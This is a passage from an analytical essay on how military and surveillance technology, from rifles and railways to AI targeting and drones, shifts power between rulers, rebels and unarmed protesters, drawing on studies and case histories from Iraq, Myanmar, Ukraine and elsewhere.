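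An average across all governments can also hide differences between them. *Military capacity and state perpetrated killings during internal conflicts* covers 60 governments and 195 rebel groups between 1990 and 2011. It links greater military capacity to more deliberate killings of civilians in autocracies and where the victims belong to an excluded ethnic group. In both situations, a government faces few political consequences for killing them. So a dictator and an elected government may well use the same weapons differently.

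How soldiers use their vehicles seems to matter more than how many they have. In *Troops or Tanks?*, Van Wie and Walden (2022) compared operations in the Iraqi cities of Ramadi and Basra and concluded that mechanization was not the critical factor. The American brigade that went to Ramadi in 2006 had Abrams tanks and Bradley fighting vehicles, equipment that should have cut it off from the population. Its commanders put small outposts in neighbourhoods and recruited men from local tribes into the police, and violence in the city had dropped sharply by mid-2007. The tanks helped the brigade enter districts where lighter troops would have taken heavy losses, but once there, the soldiers had to get out and walk. In a summary for the Irregular Warfare Initiative, Van Wie and Walden recommend relying more on troops on foot as an operation moves from clearing an area to holding it.

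Lyall and Wilson's argument about contact with civilians is much stronger than their claim that machines caused most of the fall in government victories. An army that rarely talks to civilians will struggle to punish the right people, and vehicles make it easier to avoid talking to them. This is a warning for a ruler considering automation, because a robot patrol that drives through a village and collects no information has the same problem and costs more. But an army could also get its information in some other way.

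### Information without contact

Phones were an early test of whether technology helps insurgents or governments more. Insurgents can use them to coordinate attacks, set off bombs and monitor their own members. Civilians can use them to report a bomb without being seen by neighbours at a police station, and governments can listen in. Intercepted calls played a key role in leading American forces to Abu Musab al-Zarqawi, the leader of al-Qaeda in Iraq, according to Good Authority's *Will cell phones help insurgents or the regimes they oppose?*. Nobody could have predicted which of these effects would be larger.

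Shapiro and Weidmann (2015), in *Is the Phone Mightier Than the Sword?*, compared the growth of Iraq's mobile network between 2004 and 2009 with records of attacks. Insurgent violence fell as coverage increased, both across districts and around individual new towers. To try to rule out the possibility that companies had put towers where violence was already about to fall, they compared violence in the same places before and after the towers went up. They attribute most of the effect to civilians passing on information.

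Insurgents did not always agree about whether phones helped them. Shapiro and Siegel point out in *Coordination and security* that insurgents in Afghanistan and India attacked the networks, while those in Iraq threatened companies that failed to keep them running. They trace the difference to two competing effects, since phones help rebels to organise but also help civilians to inform on them. If the network was on balance hurting Iraqi insurgents, then they wanted it either because they misjudged its effect or because each group valued its own calls more than it feared tips about the others.

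Phone tips still depended on people's willingness to help. An Iraqi who called a hotline had already decided that he wanted the Americans to catch someone, and phone coverage only made it safer for him to act on that decision. Where most people sympathise with the rebels, the same coverage might bring in very few calls. Intercepting calls doesn't require the speaker's cooperation, so it is closer to how a ruler could collect information from a population that hated him.

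Biometric records can help an army identify guerrillas. American and allied forces in Afghanistan photographed people, took their fingerprints and scanned their irises at checkpoints, in prisons and during village patrols. By the middle of 2011, the *New York Times* reported, their databases held records of about 1.5 million Afghans, roughly one in six men of fighting age. An analyst could search the databases for a fingerprint found on the tape of an unexploded bomb, and might match it to a man whom a soldier had scanned at a roadblock a year earlier.

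A fingerprint identifies a man without showing which side he is on. The database was useful when it could link him to something such as a bomb or an earlier arrest, but it held little about a farmer who let fighters sleep in his barn. Even when the authorities knew whom they wanted, they had to find him. After about 475 prisoners tunnelled out of Kandahar's main prison in April 2011, police and soldiers used biometric checks to recapture around 35 of them within days. They had records of the escapees, but many were in places where the police would not stop them.

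### Letting software choose the targets

AI could in principle connect these scattered records. Software can search a whole population's calls, locations, contacts and images, and estimate how likely each person is to be a fighter. Armies do not normally publish how often such systems are wrong, so the best-known figures come from leaks about Israel's war in Gaza. Israel heavily bombed a territory that Hamas had governed, so the war was more than a counterinsurgency, but Israel also had severe difficulty telling fighters from civilians.

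In April 2024 the Israeli outlets *+972 Magazine* and *Local Call* reported, from interviews with six intelligence officers, that a system called Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. Officers had checked a sample and found the system was right about 90% of the time. If that rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 people were on it by mistake. Some had the same name as a militant or a phone that used to belong to one. The officers said they often spent about 20 seconds on each name before approving a strike. The Israeli military denied that it used AI to identify militants and described the system as a database for cross-checking intelligence.

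An error rate of 10% would be good compared with most informers. But that rate covers only the names on the list, and most of the people killed in a strike on a house may never have been on any list. The same officers said that early in the war the army was willing to kill 15 or 20 civilians to kill one junior militant. At that rate, even perfect identification would produce violence that looks indiscriminate to the people living under it. A neighbour who sees a building full of families collapse cannot tell who the target was, and so learns nothing about how to stay safe. By Kalyvas's reasoning, such a strike can deter very little.

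An army can have the names of tens of thousands of fighters and still kill mostly other people. In August 2025 the *Guardian*, *+972* and *Local Call* reported on a classified Israeli intelligence database that named about 47,000 members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad. In May 2025 it listed around 8,900 of them as dead or probably dead, when Gaza's health ministry put the total killed at about 53,000. That would make named fighters about 17% of the dead. The Israeli military disputed the figures, and some fighters who died were surely not in the database. The percentage also covers deaths from every kind of attack, so it is not an error rate for any piece of software.

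Reuters reported in January 2025 that, according to congressional sources briefed on American intelligence, Hamas had recruited between 10,000 and 15,000 people since the war began and had lost a similar number. Many of the recruits were young and untrained, so they were not equal replacements for the fighters lost. Even an accurate list of current members leaves out people who will join later because of what the army does now.

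Rules about whom to hit also matter a great deal. The Loop's *How precision weapons make civilian suffering the point* compares two air campaigns by Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. Over Syria, their aircraft used American intelligence, followed American targeting rules, and concentrated more narrowly on military targets. In the war they led in Yemen, they targeted civilians less for a time when foreign scrutiny increased, then more again when United Nations monitoring weakened. A ruler with better information can choose targets more selectively if he wants to, but he can also use it to find hospitals to attack.

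So surveillance does seem able to replace some of the information an army loses when it stops talking to local people. The Iraqi phone study is decent evidence of that, although the gain came largely from willing informers. There is still little evidence that AI can do this without them. Gaza is a hard test, because few Palestinians wanted to help Israel and the Israeli army's tolerance for civilian deaths would have hidden most of the benefit of knowing whom to hit. A police state with cameras, identity records and time to make quiet arrests might do much better with the software Israel used there.

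### Having the names and having the soldiers

Even a government that knows who all the rebels are needs people to go after them. In Chechnya, Russia found such people among the Chechens, including many former rebels. Lyall's *Are Coethnics More Effective Counterinsurgents?* (2010) compared villages swept by Russian troops with similar ones swept by pro-Russian Chechens. Insurgent attacks were about 40% lower after the Chechen sweeps than after the Russian ones. The Chechen soldiers knew the families involved, so they could tell who was lying and make threats that people believed. Moscow solved its information problem by depending on these soldiers' leaders, the Kadyrov family, and in return gave them money and a largely free hand in running the republic.

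Mosul shows what can happen when such help is less reliable. The 101st Airborne left early in 2004, and a much smaller American force replaced it. In November insurgents attacked the city's police stations, and most of the police deserted. Many of the policemen must have known who the local insurgents were, but the insurgents also knew who the policemen were and where their families lived.

The Afghan government fell in much the same way, on a far larger scale. In 2021 it had about 300,000 soldiers and police on its payroll, several times the usual estimates of Taliban strength, though some of them did not exist. It also had an air force and more than a decade of biometric records collected by its allies. The Taliban took their first provincial capital on 6 August and entered Kabul on 15 August. By then they were driving into cities in convoys instead of hiding among civilians, so they were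 easy to identify.

Many Afghan soldiers had been willing to fight, and more than 60,000 soldiers and police had died in the war since 2001. In 2022 the American government's inspector for Afghan reconstruction concluded that the most important cause of the collapse was the decision to withdraw American troops and contractors. Those contractors maintained the aircraft that remote posts relied on for food, ammunition and rescue. Once soldiers expected no rescue and suspected that the next post was already negotiating, holding out could look like dying for a government that would be gone in a week. Local elders carried surrender offers from the Taliban to one garrison after another, and many of the garrisons accepted.

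Better surveillance of the Taliban would not have prevented this. Surveillance of the government's own officers might have revealed some of the deals, but in the last weeks few people were left to arrest those officers. Machines that could hold the posts on their own might have changed the outcome, unless they needed the same departing contractors to maintain them.

*MIT Technology Review* reported in August 2021 that one Afghan database, which the army and police had used to manage pay, held about half a million entries. They included the names of recruits' fathers and of the tribal elders who had vouched for them. Once the Taliban took over the ministries, this information could help them find the old government's soldiers.

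## How the cost of weapons shifts power between rulers and rebels, from rifles to drones

The Taliban entered Kabul with rifles and pick-up trucks and overthrew a government that had an air force. According to an old theory, such victories are easier in periods when the weapons that decide battles are cheap. A ruler has to worry more about what ordinary people think if they can afford those weapons than if only a government can. Small drones are a good test of the theory because a rebel can buy one for a few hundred dollars, but a government can buy thousands.

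### Why barricades stopped working

In his 1895 *Introduction to Karl Marx’s The Class Struggles in France 1848 to 1850*, Marx's collaborator Friedrich Engels advised socialists to stop relying on street battles. Engels, who had fought in the failed German risings of 1849, argued that insurgents almost never defeated troops the way another army would. They won when soldiers wavered or officers lost their nerve, and a barricade helped mainly by holding out until that happened. In Paris in February 1848, a civic guard stood between the crowd and the troops, and its attitude made the soldiers hesitate. That June the guard opposed a new rising from the start, and the rising failed.

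Since then, Engels argued, nearly every change had helped the army. Railways could more than double a city's garrison in a day. The new army rifle fired ten times as fast as the old one and four times as far, and one shell could demolish the best barricade. Workers could also no longer make their own ammunition, as they could in 1848. By 1895 each kind of rifle needed its own factory-made cartridges, so a captured gun was useless without the right ones.

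Engels gave a political reason too. The middle classes had turned against the workers, so a soldier looking at a barricade no longer saw "the people" behind it. Russia soon provided a rough test of whether rifles or soldiers' sympathies mattered more. In December 1905 a guards regiment came to Moscow by train and helped to crush an armed rising with artillery. In February 1917 the garrison of the Russian capital mutinied and joined the crowds, and the tsar abdicated within days. The army was better armed than in 1905, but this did not help the tsar once its soldiers had changed sides.

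### Orwell's rule

In *You and the Atom Bomb*, written two months after Hiroshima, George Orwell argued that ages tend towards despotism when the dominant weapon is expensive or hard to make, and that ordinary people have a chance when it is cheap and simple. He called tanks, battleships and bombers tyrannical weapons, and muskets, rifles and hand grenades democratic ones. He added that a simple weapon helps the weak only "so long as there is no answer to it".

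Orwell expected the atomic bomb to concentrate power further, because only three or four countries could afford to make it. He thought two or three superstates might agree not to use it on each other and rule everyone else indefinitely, in an epoch "as horribly stable as the slave empires of antiquity". If the bomb had been as cheap as a bicycle, he wrote, it might have ended the centralised police state, but it might also have returned everyone to barbarism.

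Engels thought the breech-loading rifle had made urban revolt nearly hopeless, while Orwell thought it had let Boers, Moroccans and even Tibetans fight for their independence, because it was cheap and easy to smuggle. Both were probably right about the people they had in mind. Before their war with Britain, the Boer republics could import rifles and crates of cartridges, which a factory worker in Berlin could not do. So the price of a weapon seems to matter less than whether a particular group can get it and keep it supplied.

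Orwell also believed that every military development after the rifle had favoured the state over the individual. Yet by Arreguín-Toft's count, the weaker side won about half of the lopsided wars of the next fifty years. Orwell had allowed that a new "method of fighting" might reverse the trend if it did not depend on heavy industry, and guerrilla war fits that description. But many guerrillas were given rifles made in Soviet or Chinese factories, so the cost of making the weapons hardly mattered to them.

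### Rulers who needed millions of soldiers

The sociologist Stanislav Andreski asked how many people a ruler needs to fight his wars. In *Military Organization and Society* (1954), he proposed the military participation ratio, the share of a population that a society uses in war. Margulies's *Drafting restraint* uses a modern version, the size of the military relative to society. According to Liberty and Power's *Stanislav Andreski* (2005), Andreski thought that military organisation shapes a society mainly by determining who can use violence.

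*The economics of social stratification in premodern societies* (Rowthorn, Guzmán and Rodríguez-Sickert, 2011) summarises Andreski's historical evidence that when weapons and training became more expensive, a smaller share of people fought, and those who did became richer compared with everyone else. The paper's own model produces the same pattern without any bargaining between lords and peasants. Raising and equipping a warrior's child costs more than raising a peasant's, so warrior families stop growing at a higher income than peasant families do. If arms become more expensive, there are fewer warriors for each peasant and each warrior is richer, while peasants' incomes stay the same. Andreski's pattern is therefore weak evidence that peasants suffered because their lords no longer needed them as soldiers.

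Andreski did not think a large army guaranteed freedom. He associated the growth of armed forces with stricter hierarchy and more state control of the economy. He expected that better transport and organised armies' growing advantage over unarmed people would make it "fairly easy" to hold down the population of the whole world.

The largest armies in history followed an expensive invention, the railway. Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage (2012), in *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army*, measured the armies of thirteen great powers between 1600 and 2000. An army of millions that lived off the land, as armies did before railways, would soon have starved. Trains could feed millions of men, and the telegraph let generals command them. These are the averages for great powers in years when they were at war:

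| Century | Size of armed forces | Share of population |
|---|---|---|
| 17th | 95,000 | 1.8% |
| 18th | 180,000 | 1.6% |
| 19th | 482,000 | 1.7% |
| 20th | 2,763,000 | 3.4% |

The rise in army size began after 1859, when France became the first country to make major use of railways in a war. Onorato and colleagues compared each country with its own past and found that wartime forces were about 2 million men larger on average after that date. They found no such jump after 1789, although many scholars credit the French Revolution with inventing the nation in arms. Countries with more track also mobilised a larger share of their people. Governments that wanted big armies may have built more railways, which would also explain this link, but other research suggests that governments expecting war usually took control of existing lines instead of laying more.

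Mobilisation fell again after 1970. Onorato and colleagues attribute this to missiles and guided weapons, which let a state destroy distant targets without sending an army. The evidence for this is weaker because great powers fought few wars after 1970. The results were also similar when they dated the change to 1957, the year of the first operational intercontinental ballistic missile, so nuclear weapons may explain part of the fall.

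Railways both weakened and strengthened ordinary people's power. Governments could send troops to a rebellious city overnight, which made barricades hopeless. But railways also allowed rival states to build enormous armies, so a government that wanted to keep up had to put millions of its own people in uniform.

A government can conscript men more easily than it can make them fight well, because they can hide, desert or surrender. Rulers who needed millions of conscripts therefore sometimes offered them the vote in return. Ingesson, Lindberg and colleagues (2018), in *The Martial Origins of Democracy*, tested this idea on countries where some men still could not vote. In a given year, a country with conscription had an 11.9% chance of extending the vote to more men if it was at war and a 2.3% chance if it was at peace. Without conscription, the chance was about 1.5% in either case. If those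 rates held through a four-year war, the chance of extending the vote at least once would be about 40% with conscription and 6% without it.

The estimate rests on only 47 extensions of the vote, but it is more convincing because conscription had no similar link with votes for women, whom these armies did not conscript. Britain began drafting men in 1916 and gave nearly all men the vote in 1918.

Soldiers gained less power from this bargain than their right to vote suggests. Ingesson and colleagues found that conscription neither made a transition to democracy more likely nor protected democracies from coups. The German Empire let all men over 25 vote from 1871, but its chancellor still answered to the emperor. A ruler can also recruit soldiers with money instead of political rights. After Russia called up 300,000 men in September 2022, hundreds of thousands of others left the country. The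 government then relied mainly on volunteers, and by 2024 many regions were offering signing bonuses worth more than a year's average wage.

### Myanmar's drone war

Orwell's rule conflates two features of the rifle. Rifles were cheap, and each needed someone willing to carry it, so an army could not use more rifles than it had willing people. Small drones are also cheap, but one operator can use up many of them. A government with money and suppliers can therefore use drones to make up for some of the soldiers it lacks.

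Myanmar's army overthrew an elected government in February 2021. Young people from the cities brought technical skills to the borderlands, where they fled to join areas in which ethnic armies had fought the state for decades. DW's *Myanmar's armed rebel groups lose edge in drone warfare* (2025) reports that they learned to use commercial drones partly from online videos of the war in Ukraine. The resistance's first reported drone strike was in December 2021, according to *The war from the sky* (2025) by ACLED, a research group that records political violence worldwide. Late in 2023 an alliance of ethnic armies used drones in large numbers in Operation 1027, an offensive in the north-east that caused the military's largest loss of territory in the war.

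Myanmar's military still had jets, but it was running short of soldiers and of the foreign currency it needed for fuel. It began enforcing a conscription law in February 2024, but the recruits did not replace its losses, and soldiers often deserted when they met the enemy. Drones cost less than jets and took less training to operate, so they were as useful to a government short of reliable soldiers as they had been to rebels without aircraft.

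The military caught up partly by buying more drones from China and Russia, along with training for a dedicated drone force. Su Mon Thant, who wrote the ACLED report, told DW that the military could order a thousand drones from China at once while resistance groups were trying to get two in three months. China also restricted exports of drones and parts to Myanmar in late 2024, at the military's request. An agricultural drone that cost the resistance about $3,000 in 2023 cost about $6,250 by 2025, though border closures and inflation also contributed.

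The military also installed jammers at almost all its major bases to cut the link between drones and their operators. One small group in the central Sagaing region went back to fighting on the ground after losing seven drones. Richer groups, such as the Kachin Independence Army in the far north, coped better.

ACLED recorded more than 130 drone strike events by the resistance and five or six by the military in January 2024, compared with fewer than 40 by the resistance and nearly 50 by the military in February 2025. The resistance's count fell about twice as much as the military's rose, which suggests that jamming and supply problems did more to close the gap than the military's own strikes did. But January 2024 was the height of a rebel offensive, so starting the comparison there makes the fall look steeper. ACLED's count also excludes strikes during battles, where drones may matter most.

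Drones helped the military slow attacks and retake some villages. ACLED recorded at least 191 people killed by the military's drone strikes, at least 158 of them civilians, though resistance fighters said that many more of their own had died than the media reported. During the siege of the last army base in Falam, a town in the west, the military bombed constantly and kept its jammers on, but infantry took the base with small arms.

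Chinese diplomacy may have helped Myanmar's military as much as Chinese drones did. In April 2025, under pressure from Beijing, one ethnic army handed back Lashio, the largest town the rebels had captured in Operation 1027. The military retook several other towns that year. In *Misreading Myanmar's War* (June 2026), Myers judged that the resistance had come close to victory in 2025 and had slipped since, but that the military's gains did not mean it was about to win. YAC News' *Five years after the coup, Myanmar's resistance holds more than a third* (2026) reports that the regime had Russian jets and Chinese drones but was still fighting across the country in September.

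On 4 September the military launched Operation 4926 against the Arakan Army, which controls most of Rakhine State on the western coast. Sai Wansai (2026), in *Junta's 'Major' Offensive Falters*, calls it the military's most aggressive attempt in years to retake territory there. By 4 December the offensive had achieved little, according to Myanmar Now's *Three months into its all-out counteroffensive, the Myanmar junta makes little headway* (2026).

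By then the rebels could also counter the military's drones. Burma News International's *Arakan Army Uses Electronic Warfare to Neutralize Junta Drones in Magway Region* reports that in September the Arakan Army brought down attack drones and large drones carrying food and ammunition to a besieged base. Karen News' *Myanmar Junta Deploys FPV Suicide Drones South of Myawaddy Following Frontline Losses* (2026) reports that the military turned to small attack drones in the east in November after losing many infantrymen. Stray shells had also landed in Thailand and drawn warnings from Bangkok.

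Both armies still depend on foreign factories. At the end of November Min Aung Hlaing, the general who led the coup and is now president, asked Thailand's prime minister to stop drone exports, according to Radio Free Asia's Burmese service (2026). Drones have the same weakness as the cartridges in Engels's account. They are cheap for anyone who can reach the supplier, but governments have more ways than rebels to put pressure on suppliers.

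### Who can get drones, and where they work

Small commercial drones and large military ones have very different political effects. Turkey's Bayraktar TB2, a popular military model, costs several million dollars and needs a runway and a trained crew, and buyers need the Turkish government's approval. It is cheaper than a fighter jet, but by Orwell's standards it is closer to the bomber than to the rifle, and such aircraft have mostly gone to governments.

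Armed drones probably did a lot to help Ethiopia's government turn back a rebel advance in 2021. That November, rebels from the northern region of Tigray came within about 200 kilometres of the capital, Addis Ababa. The government used drones obtained abroad, reportedly from Turkey, Iran and the United Arab Emirates, to attack the rebels' columns and supply routes. The rebels had little defence against the drones and withdrew to Tigray in December. The drones were not the only cause, because the rebels had also stretched their supply lines a long way through hostile country and the government had recruited huge numbers of new fighters.

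Drones have helped the same government much less against the Fano, militias in the neighbouring Amhara region that rebelled in 2023. The Fano fight mostly as guerrillas in mountainous country where many people support them. After two years of drone strikes, which killed many civilians, the Fano still held much of the countryside. In Tigray, the peace agreement of 2022 began to break down in early 2026, when federal and Tigrayan forces clashed again. By September, YAC News was reporting that Tigrayans were stockpiling food and cash as war returned to the north.

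In Sudan both sides have had foreign suppliers. Since April 2023 the army has been fighting the Rapid Support Forces (RSF), a paramilitary group that used to serve the same rulers. Iranian drones helped the army recover ground around Khartoum in 2024, and it retook the capital in March 2025. Within weeks the RSF was sending long-range drones against Port Sudan, the army's wartime seat of government, hundreds of kilometres from the front. United Nations experts have found credible evidence that the United Arab Emirates armed the RSF, but the Emirates deny doing so.

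In October 2025, after a siege of about eighteen months, the RSF captured El Fasher, the army's last major stronghold in the western region of Darfur. Early in 2026 the army broke through to two besieged towns farther east. Drones let each side hit places it could not reach on the ground, but neither gained a lasting advantage from them. The RSF also has a rich patron, so its experience is weak evidence of what ordinary people could do with the same weapons.

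Distance has limited what drones can do for the military governments of the Sahel, the dry belt south of the Sahara. Mali's army bought Turkish drones and, with Russian mercenaries, recaptured the northern town of Kidal from separatists in November 2023. But Mali is more than twice the size of France, and a few aircraft cannot watch all its roads. In September 2025 JNIM, an alliance of jihadist groups linked to al-Qaeda, began attacking the tanker trucks that bring in the country's fuel. In late October the government closed schools nationwide for two weeks because of the fuel shortage. JNIM has also used small armed drones of its own against army posts in Mali and Burkina Faso.

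Large drones have therefore helped governments most against forces that moved in the open and could not shoot back. They have helped much less against guerrillas who mix with civilians, because telling the two apart is as hard from the air as from a tank. Small drones helped Myanmar's rebels, but less after the army found good ways to counter them. Their effect also seems larger where heavy weapons are scarce, as they were for these rebels.

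### When nobody can advance

Some analysts think drones mainly help the defender, whether that is a government or its enemies. An attacker has to gather troops and vehicles and bring them forward, and drones make it very hard to do so unseen. The defender can then strike them before they reach his lines. If both armies can do this, neither can advance quickly, and more wars may end in draws, which were already becoming common before drones.

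Most of the evidence comes from Ukraine. Russia captured about 5,000 square kilometres in 2025, less than 1% of Ukraine, and suffered very heavy casualties. In January 2026 the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, estimated that Russia's main offensives since early 2024 had advanced between 15 and 70 metres a day. Drones made movement dangerous well over ten kilometres behind the front, so soldiers went forward in twos and threes, often on foot.

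Drones probably made an existing stalemate in Ukraine harder to escape. Ukraine's offensive in the summer of 2023 stalled largely because of minefields and prepared defences, before small drones dominated the battlefield. Strong air defences on both sides have also kept aircraft from breaking the deadlock.

Surprise attacks can still succeed. In August 2024 Ukrainian troops crossed into Russia's thinly defended Kursk region and took roughly 1,000 square kilometres in about two weeks. Russia later concentrated some of its best drone units on the main road supplying the Ukrainian troops, and by mid-March 2025 Ukraine had lost most of the ground. Drones helped the Russian army attack by cutting off the Ukrainian defenders' supplies.

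Access to technology can also change suddenly. In February 2026 the American company SpaceX blocked Russian forces' unauthorised use of its Starlink satellite internet, which they relied on to coordinate their units. Ukraine then retook about 200 square kilometres in five days, its fastest advance since 2023.

Ukraine still needs soldiers to fight the war. President Volodymyr Zelensky said in January 2025 that the country had 880,000 people under arms. That is about 2% of its pre-war population, a larger share than the average great power at war mobilised in the nineteenth century. Ukraine is trying to reduce that need. In September 2026 YAC News reported that Mykhailo Fedorov, who had built up the country's "Army of Drones", was launching an "Army of Robots" to take soldiers out of the line of fire.

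A stalemate suits a ruler who still holds the capital, as Myanmar's generals do. It may also let rebels keep a region they already govern, but they will struggle to reach the capital if the soldiers in between are willing to fight.

In Syria, many government soldiers were not willing to fight. The front lines in the north-west had barely moved since a ceasefire in March 2020, and both sides had drones. On 27 November 2024 Hayat Tahrir al-Sham, an Islamist group that ran most of Idlib province, attacked with its allies. They took Aleppo within three days and entered Damascus on 8 December. Drones helped them break through the first defences, but after that many government units left their posts with little or no fighting. The soldiers were badly paid, and their foreign protectors could not save them, since Russia was tied down in Ukraine and Israel had badly weakened Hezbollah, the Lebanese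 militia that had fought for Bashar al-Assad earlier in the war. Assad ordered a 50% pay rise for career soldiers on 4 December, four days before he fled to Moscow.

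## How unarmed uprisings win, and whether they now win less

The Syrian soldiers who left their posts in 2024 had an armed enemy advancing on them. People in an unarmed uprising have to get soldiers and police to stop obeying orders without being able to fight them. Researchers usually call such uprisings nonviolent or civil resistance, but the political scientist Mark Beissinger told the podcast Democracy Paradox that he prefers "unarmed" because some of them involve a lot of violence.

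When a large enough crowd gathers in a capital, shops run out of food, cash machines run out of money, and offices close. Neither governments nor protesters, who need food and wages too, can put up with this for long, so urban uprisings tend to be short. Ukraine's Orange Revolution of 2004 lasted 17 days, and Egypt's uprising of 2011 lasted 18.

Soldiers are less willing to fire on a large crowd, which makes it harder for a ruler to clear the streets by force. Suppose a soldier has 100 relatives and friends, and people join protests more or less at random. The chance that he knows someone in the crowd is about 10% if 0.1% of the population is protesting, and about 63% if 1% is. A large crowd also changes what he expects to happen if he refuses to shoot. If he refuses alone, he will probably go to prison, but if most of his unit refuses, there may be nobody left to arrest him. Once he thinks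 the government is about to fall, obeying it may be more dangerous than refusing.

Protesters who take up arms lose much of this advantage, since a soldier under fire has an obvious reason to shoot back. Chenoweth and Stephan (2011), in *Why Civil Resistance Works*, add that unarmed campaigns attract more people because joining one takes less physical ability, training and commitment. Larger campaigns cause more disruption and include more people with connections inside the government and the army.

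### Leipzig and Beijing in 1989

On 9 October 1989 about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig, in East Germany, to demand political freedoms. Many of them feared a massacre. East Germany's leaders had publicly approved of the killings in Beijing that June, and three days before the march a militia commander had warned in the local newspaper that his men would use weapons if necessary. Thousands of police, soldiers and militiamen were waiting in the city, although some militiamen had not reported for duty.

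The conductor Kurt Masur and five other people, three of them local Communist Party officials, appealed for calm over the city's loudspeakers. Helmut Hackenberg, the acting party chief in the district, telephoned Egon Krenz, a member of the leadership in Berlin, to ask what to do. Krenz said he would call back, but the crowd was bigger than the police had prepared for, and Hackenberg let it pass before Krenz called. More than 100,000 people marched the next Monday. Two days after that the party removed its leader, Erich Honecker, and the Berlin Wall opened on 9 November.

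The protests in Beijing were much bigger. Up to a million people filled the streets in mid-May. When the government declared martial law on 20 May, residents surrounded the army's trucks, argued with the soldiers and brought them food, and the troops pulled back. General Xu Qinxian, who commanded the 38th Army, refused to lead his men into the city and later went to prison for it.

Deng Xiaoping and his allies then sidelined the party leader, Zhao Ziyang, who opposed martial law. They replaced Xu and brought in far more troops from several regions. On the night of 3 June, soldiers, including Xu's old army, shot their way to Tiananmen Square. Estimates of the dead range from several hundred to several thousand.

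So the size of the crowd did not decide the outcome. In Beijing, the first attempt to clear the streets failed because the soldiers were reluctant, but the leaders agreed on what they wanted and had two weeks to assemble units that would obey. In Leipzig, local officials had no clear order from Berlin, and their superiors couldn't count on the Soviet army, which had crushed an East German rising in 1953 but stayed in its barracks in 1989.

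Rulers can also recruit police who have few ties to the people they might have to shoot. Bahrain's Sunni monarchy, which rules a mostly Shia population, had recruited many of its police from among Sunnis abroad. In 2011 an unusually large share of Bahrainis protested against the monarchy, but its security forces stayed loyal, Saudi and Emirati forces arrived to help, and it crushed the movement. A ruler with armed machines could take this approach further.

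### How often unarmed campaigns succeed

Chenoweth and Stephan collected data on 323 armed and unarmed campaigns from 1900 to 2006, all of which aimed to remove a national leader, expel an occupier or colonial power, or secede. A campaign counted as a success if it achieved its aim within about a year of its peak, at least partly through its own efforts. Chenoweth told Nicholasen in *The Lasting Power of Nonviolent Resistance* that about half of the unarmed campaigns succeeded, compared with about a quarter of the armed ones.

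Chenoweth (2020), in *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance*, extended the count to 2019, by which time 565 campaigns had ended:

| Result | Unarmed campaigns | Armed campaigns |
|---|---|---|
| Success, 1900–2019 | 51% | 26% |
| Limited success, 1900–2019 | 16% | 12% |
| Failure, 1900–2019 | 33% | 61% |
| Success since 2010 | under 34% | 8% |

From the 1960s until about 2010, the success rate for unarmed campaigns stayed above 40%, and it reached 65% in the 1990s. The recent rate is therefore far below that of the 1990s, but less far below the long-run average.

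Researchers dispute whether unarmed methods work better than armed ones. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for Peaceful Resistance?*, Crabtree and Holbein (2026) reanalysed Chenoweth and Stephan's 2011 book. They found that the book had misreported some results and that others did not hold steady under modest, reasonable changes to the statistical models. They conclude that the data provide no clear basis for calling unarmed campaigns substantially more effective, though they do not claim that such campaigns backfire. Chenoweth and Stephan issued corrected tables in April 2026 and published a defence of their evidence in August.

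It is hard to tell whether unarmed methods work better than armed ones, because people do not choose their methods at random. If they march where the police seem likely to waver and take up arms elsewhere, unarmed campaigns will win more often even if marching has no advantage of its own. This complicates the comparison but doesn't change how often unarmed campaigns have won.

Dworschak (2023), in *Civil resistance in the streetlight*, warns that researchers may have overlooked cases by searching where information was easiest to find. As with armed revolts, the missing cases are probably mostly failures, which would make the recorded success rate too high. This could also exaggerate the recent decline. If the internet has made failed movements easier to find, the recorded success rate would fall even if movements were succeeding as often as before.

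*The decline in success of nonviolent conflicts* (Holmberg, 2023) cites an early finding by Stephan and Chenoweth that defection by the security forces makes an unarmed campaign 46 times more likely to succeed. If this meant 46 times the probability, no more than about 2% of campaigns without defection could succeed, so the figure is presumably a ratio of odds. It also probably overstates the effect of defection, because soldiers sometimes desert a government when they can see that it is already falling.

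Holmberg also cites the 2011 book's finding that repression reduces a campaign's chance of success by 35%. On these figures, rulers who use violence against protesters tend to do better, even though it can bring more people onto the streets.

### One in three, or one in ten

Harvard's Nonviolent Action Lab, which Chenoweth directs, gives a much bleaker figure than 34%. It reports that about 90% of mass movements demanding democracy since 2010 have been defeated, but does not explain how it reached that number.

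Failures after 2019 cannot account for the gap. Chenoweth counted 96 unarmed campaigns that began between 2010 and 2019. If a third of them succeeded, there were 32 successes. For those 32 to be only 10% of the total, more than 200 further campaigns would have had to begin since 2019 and all of them fail.

The Lab may be describing a narrower group, since Chenoweth's 34% also covers movements for independence and movements whose members mainly wanted a particular leader gone. But this doesn't explain much of the difference either. If democracy movements were half of the total and only 10% of them succeeded, the other half would have had to succeed nearly 60% of the time to produce an average of 34%.

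The gap would be easier to explain if the Lab used a stricter definition of success, such as a lasting democracy. Sudanese protesters brought down Omar al-Bashir in 2019, which counts as a success by Chenoweth's definition, but the generals seized full power in 2021. If only three in ten successful campaigns led to a lasting democracy, a 34% success rate would become about 10%. This is a guess about what the Lab counted, but it fits the finding by Geddes and colleagues that most leadership changes in autocracies do not lead to democracy. The 34% figure is probably the better guide to whether people can still remove a ruler.

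Published success rates stop at 2019. Chenoweth's team has a version of the dataset that runs to 2021, but Chenoweth's *Data Projects* page lists its release date as undecided. Thaler (2026), in *Protest and Change in an Undemocratic Moment*, dates the decline of unarmed resistance to around 2012, but notes that protesters have since toppled governments in Sri Lanka, Bangladesh, Nepal and Madagascar.

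Sri Lanka and Nepal had governments that voters could have removed, so they are weak evidence about autocracies. Bangladesh is better evidence, because Sheikh Hasina had ruled since 2009 through a series of elections that the opposition boycotted or called rigged. Her security forces killed hundreds of protesters in the summer of 2024. She fled in August after army commanders decided that their troops would not shoot civilians to enforce a curfew. In Madagascar, an elite army unit joined the protesters in October 2025, and one of its colonels became president. But in Iran, the security forces obeyed orders, killed thousands of protesters in January 2026 and put down the uprising.

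### More uprisings and more victories

Beissinger's conclusion looks like the opposite of Chenoweth's. His book *The Revolutionary City* (2022) draws on 345 attempted revolutions, successful or not, between 1900 and 2014. In Review of Democracy's *Revolutions have succeeded more often in our time*, he defines a revolution as "a mass siege of an established government by its own population" that aims to change the regime and bring about substantial political or social change. The rate of successful revolutions rose from about one every two years in the early twentieth century to about two a year by the early twenty-first.

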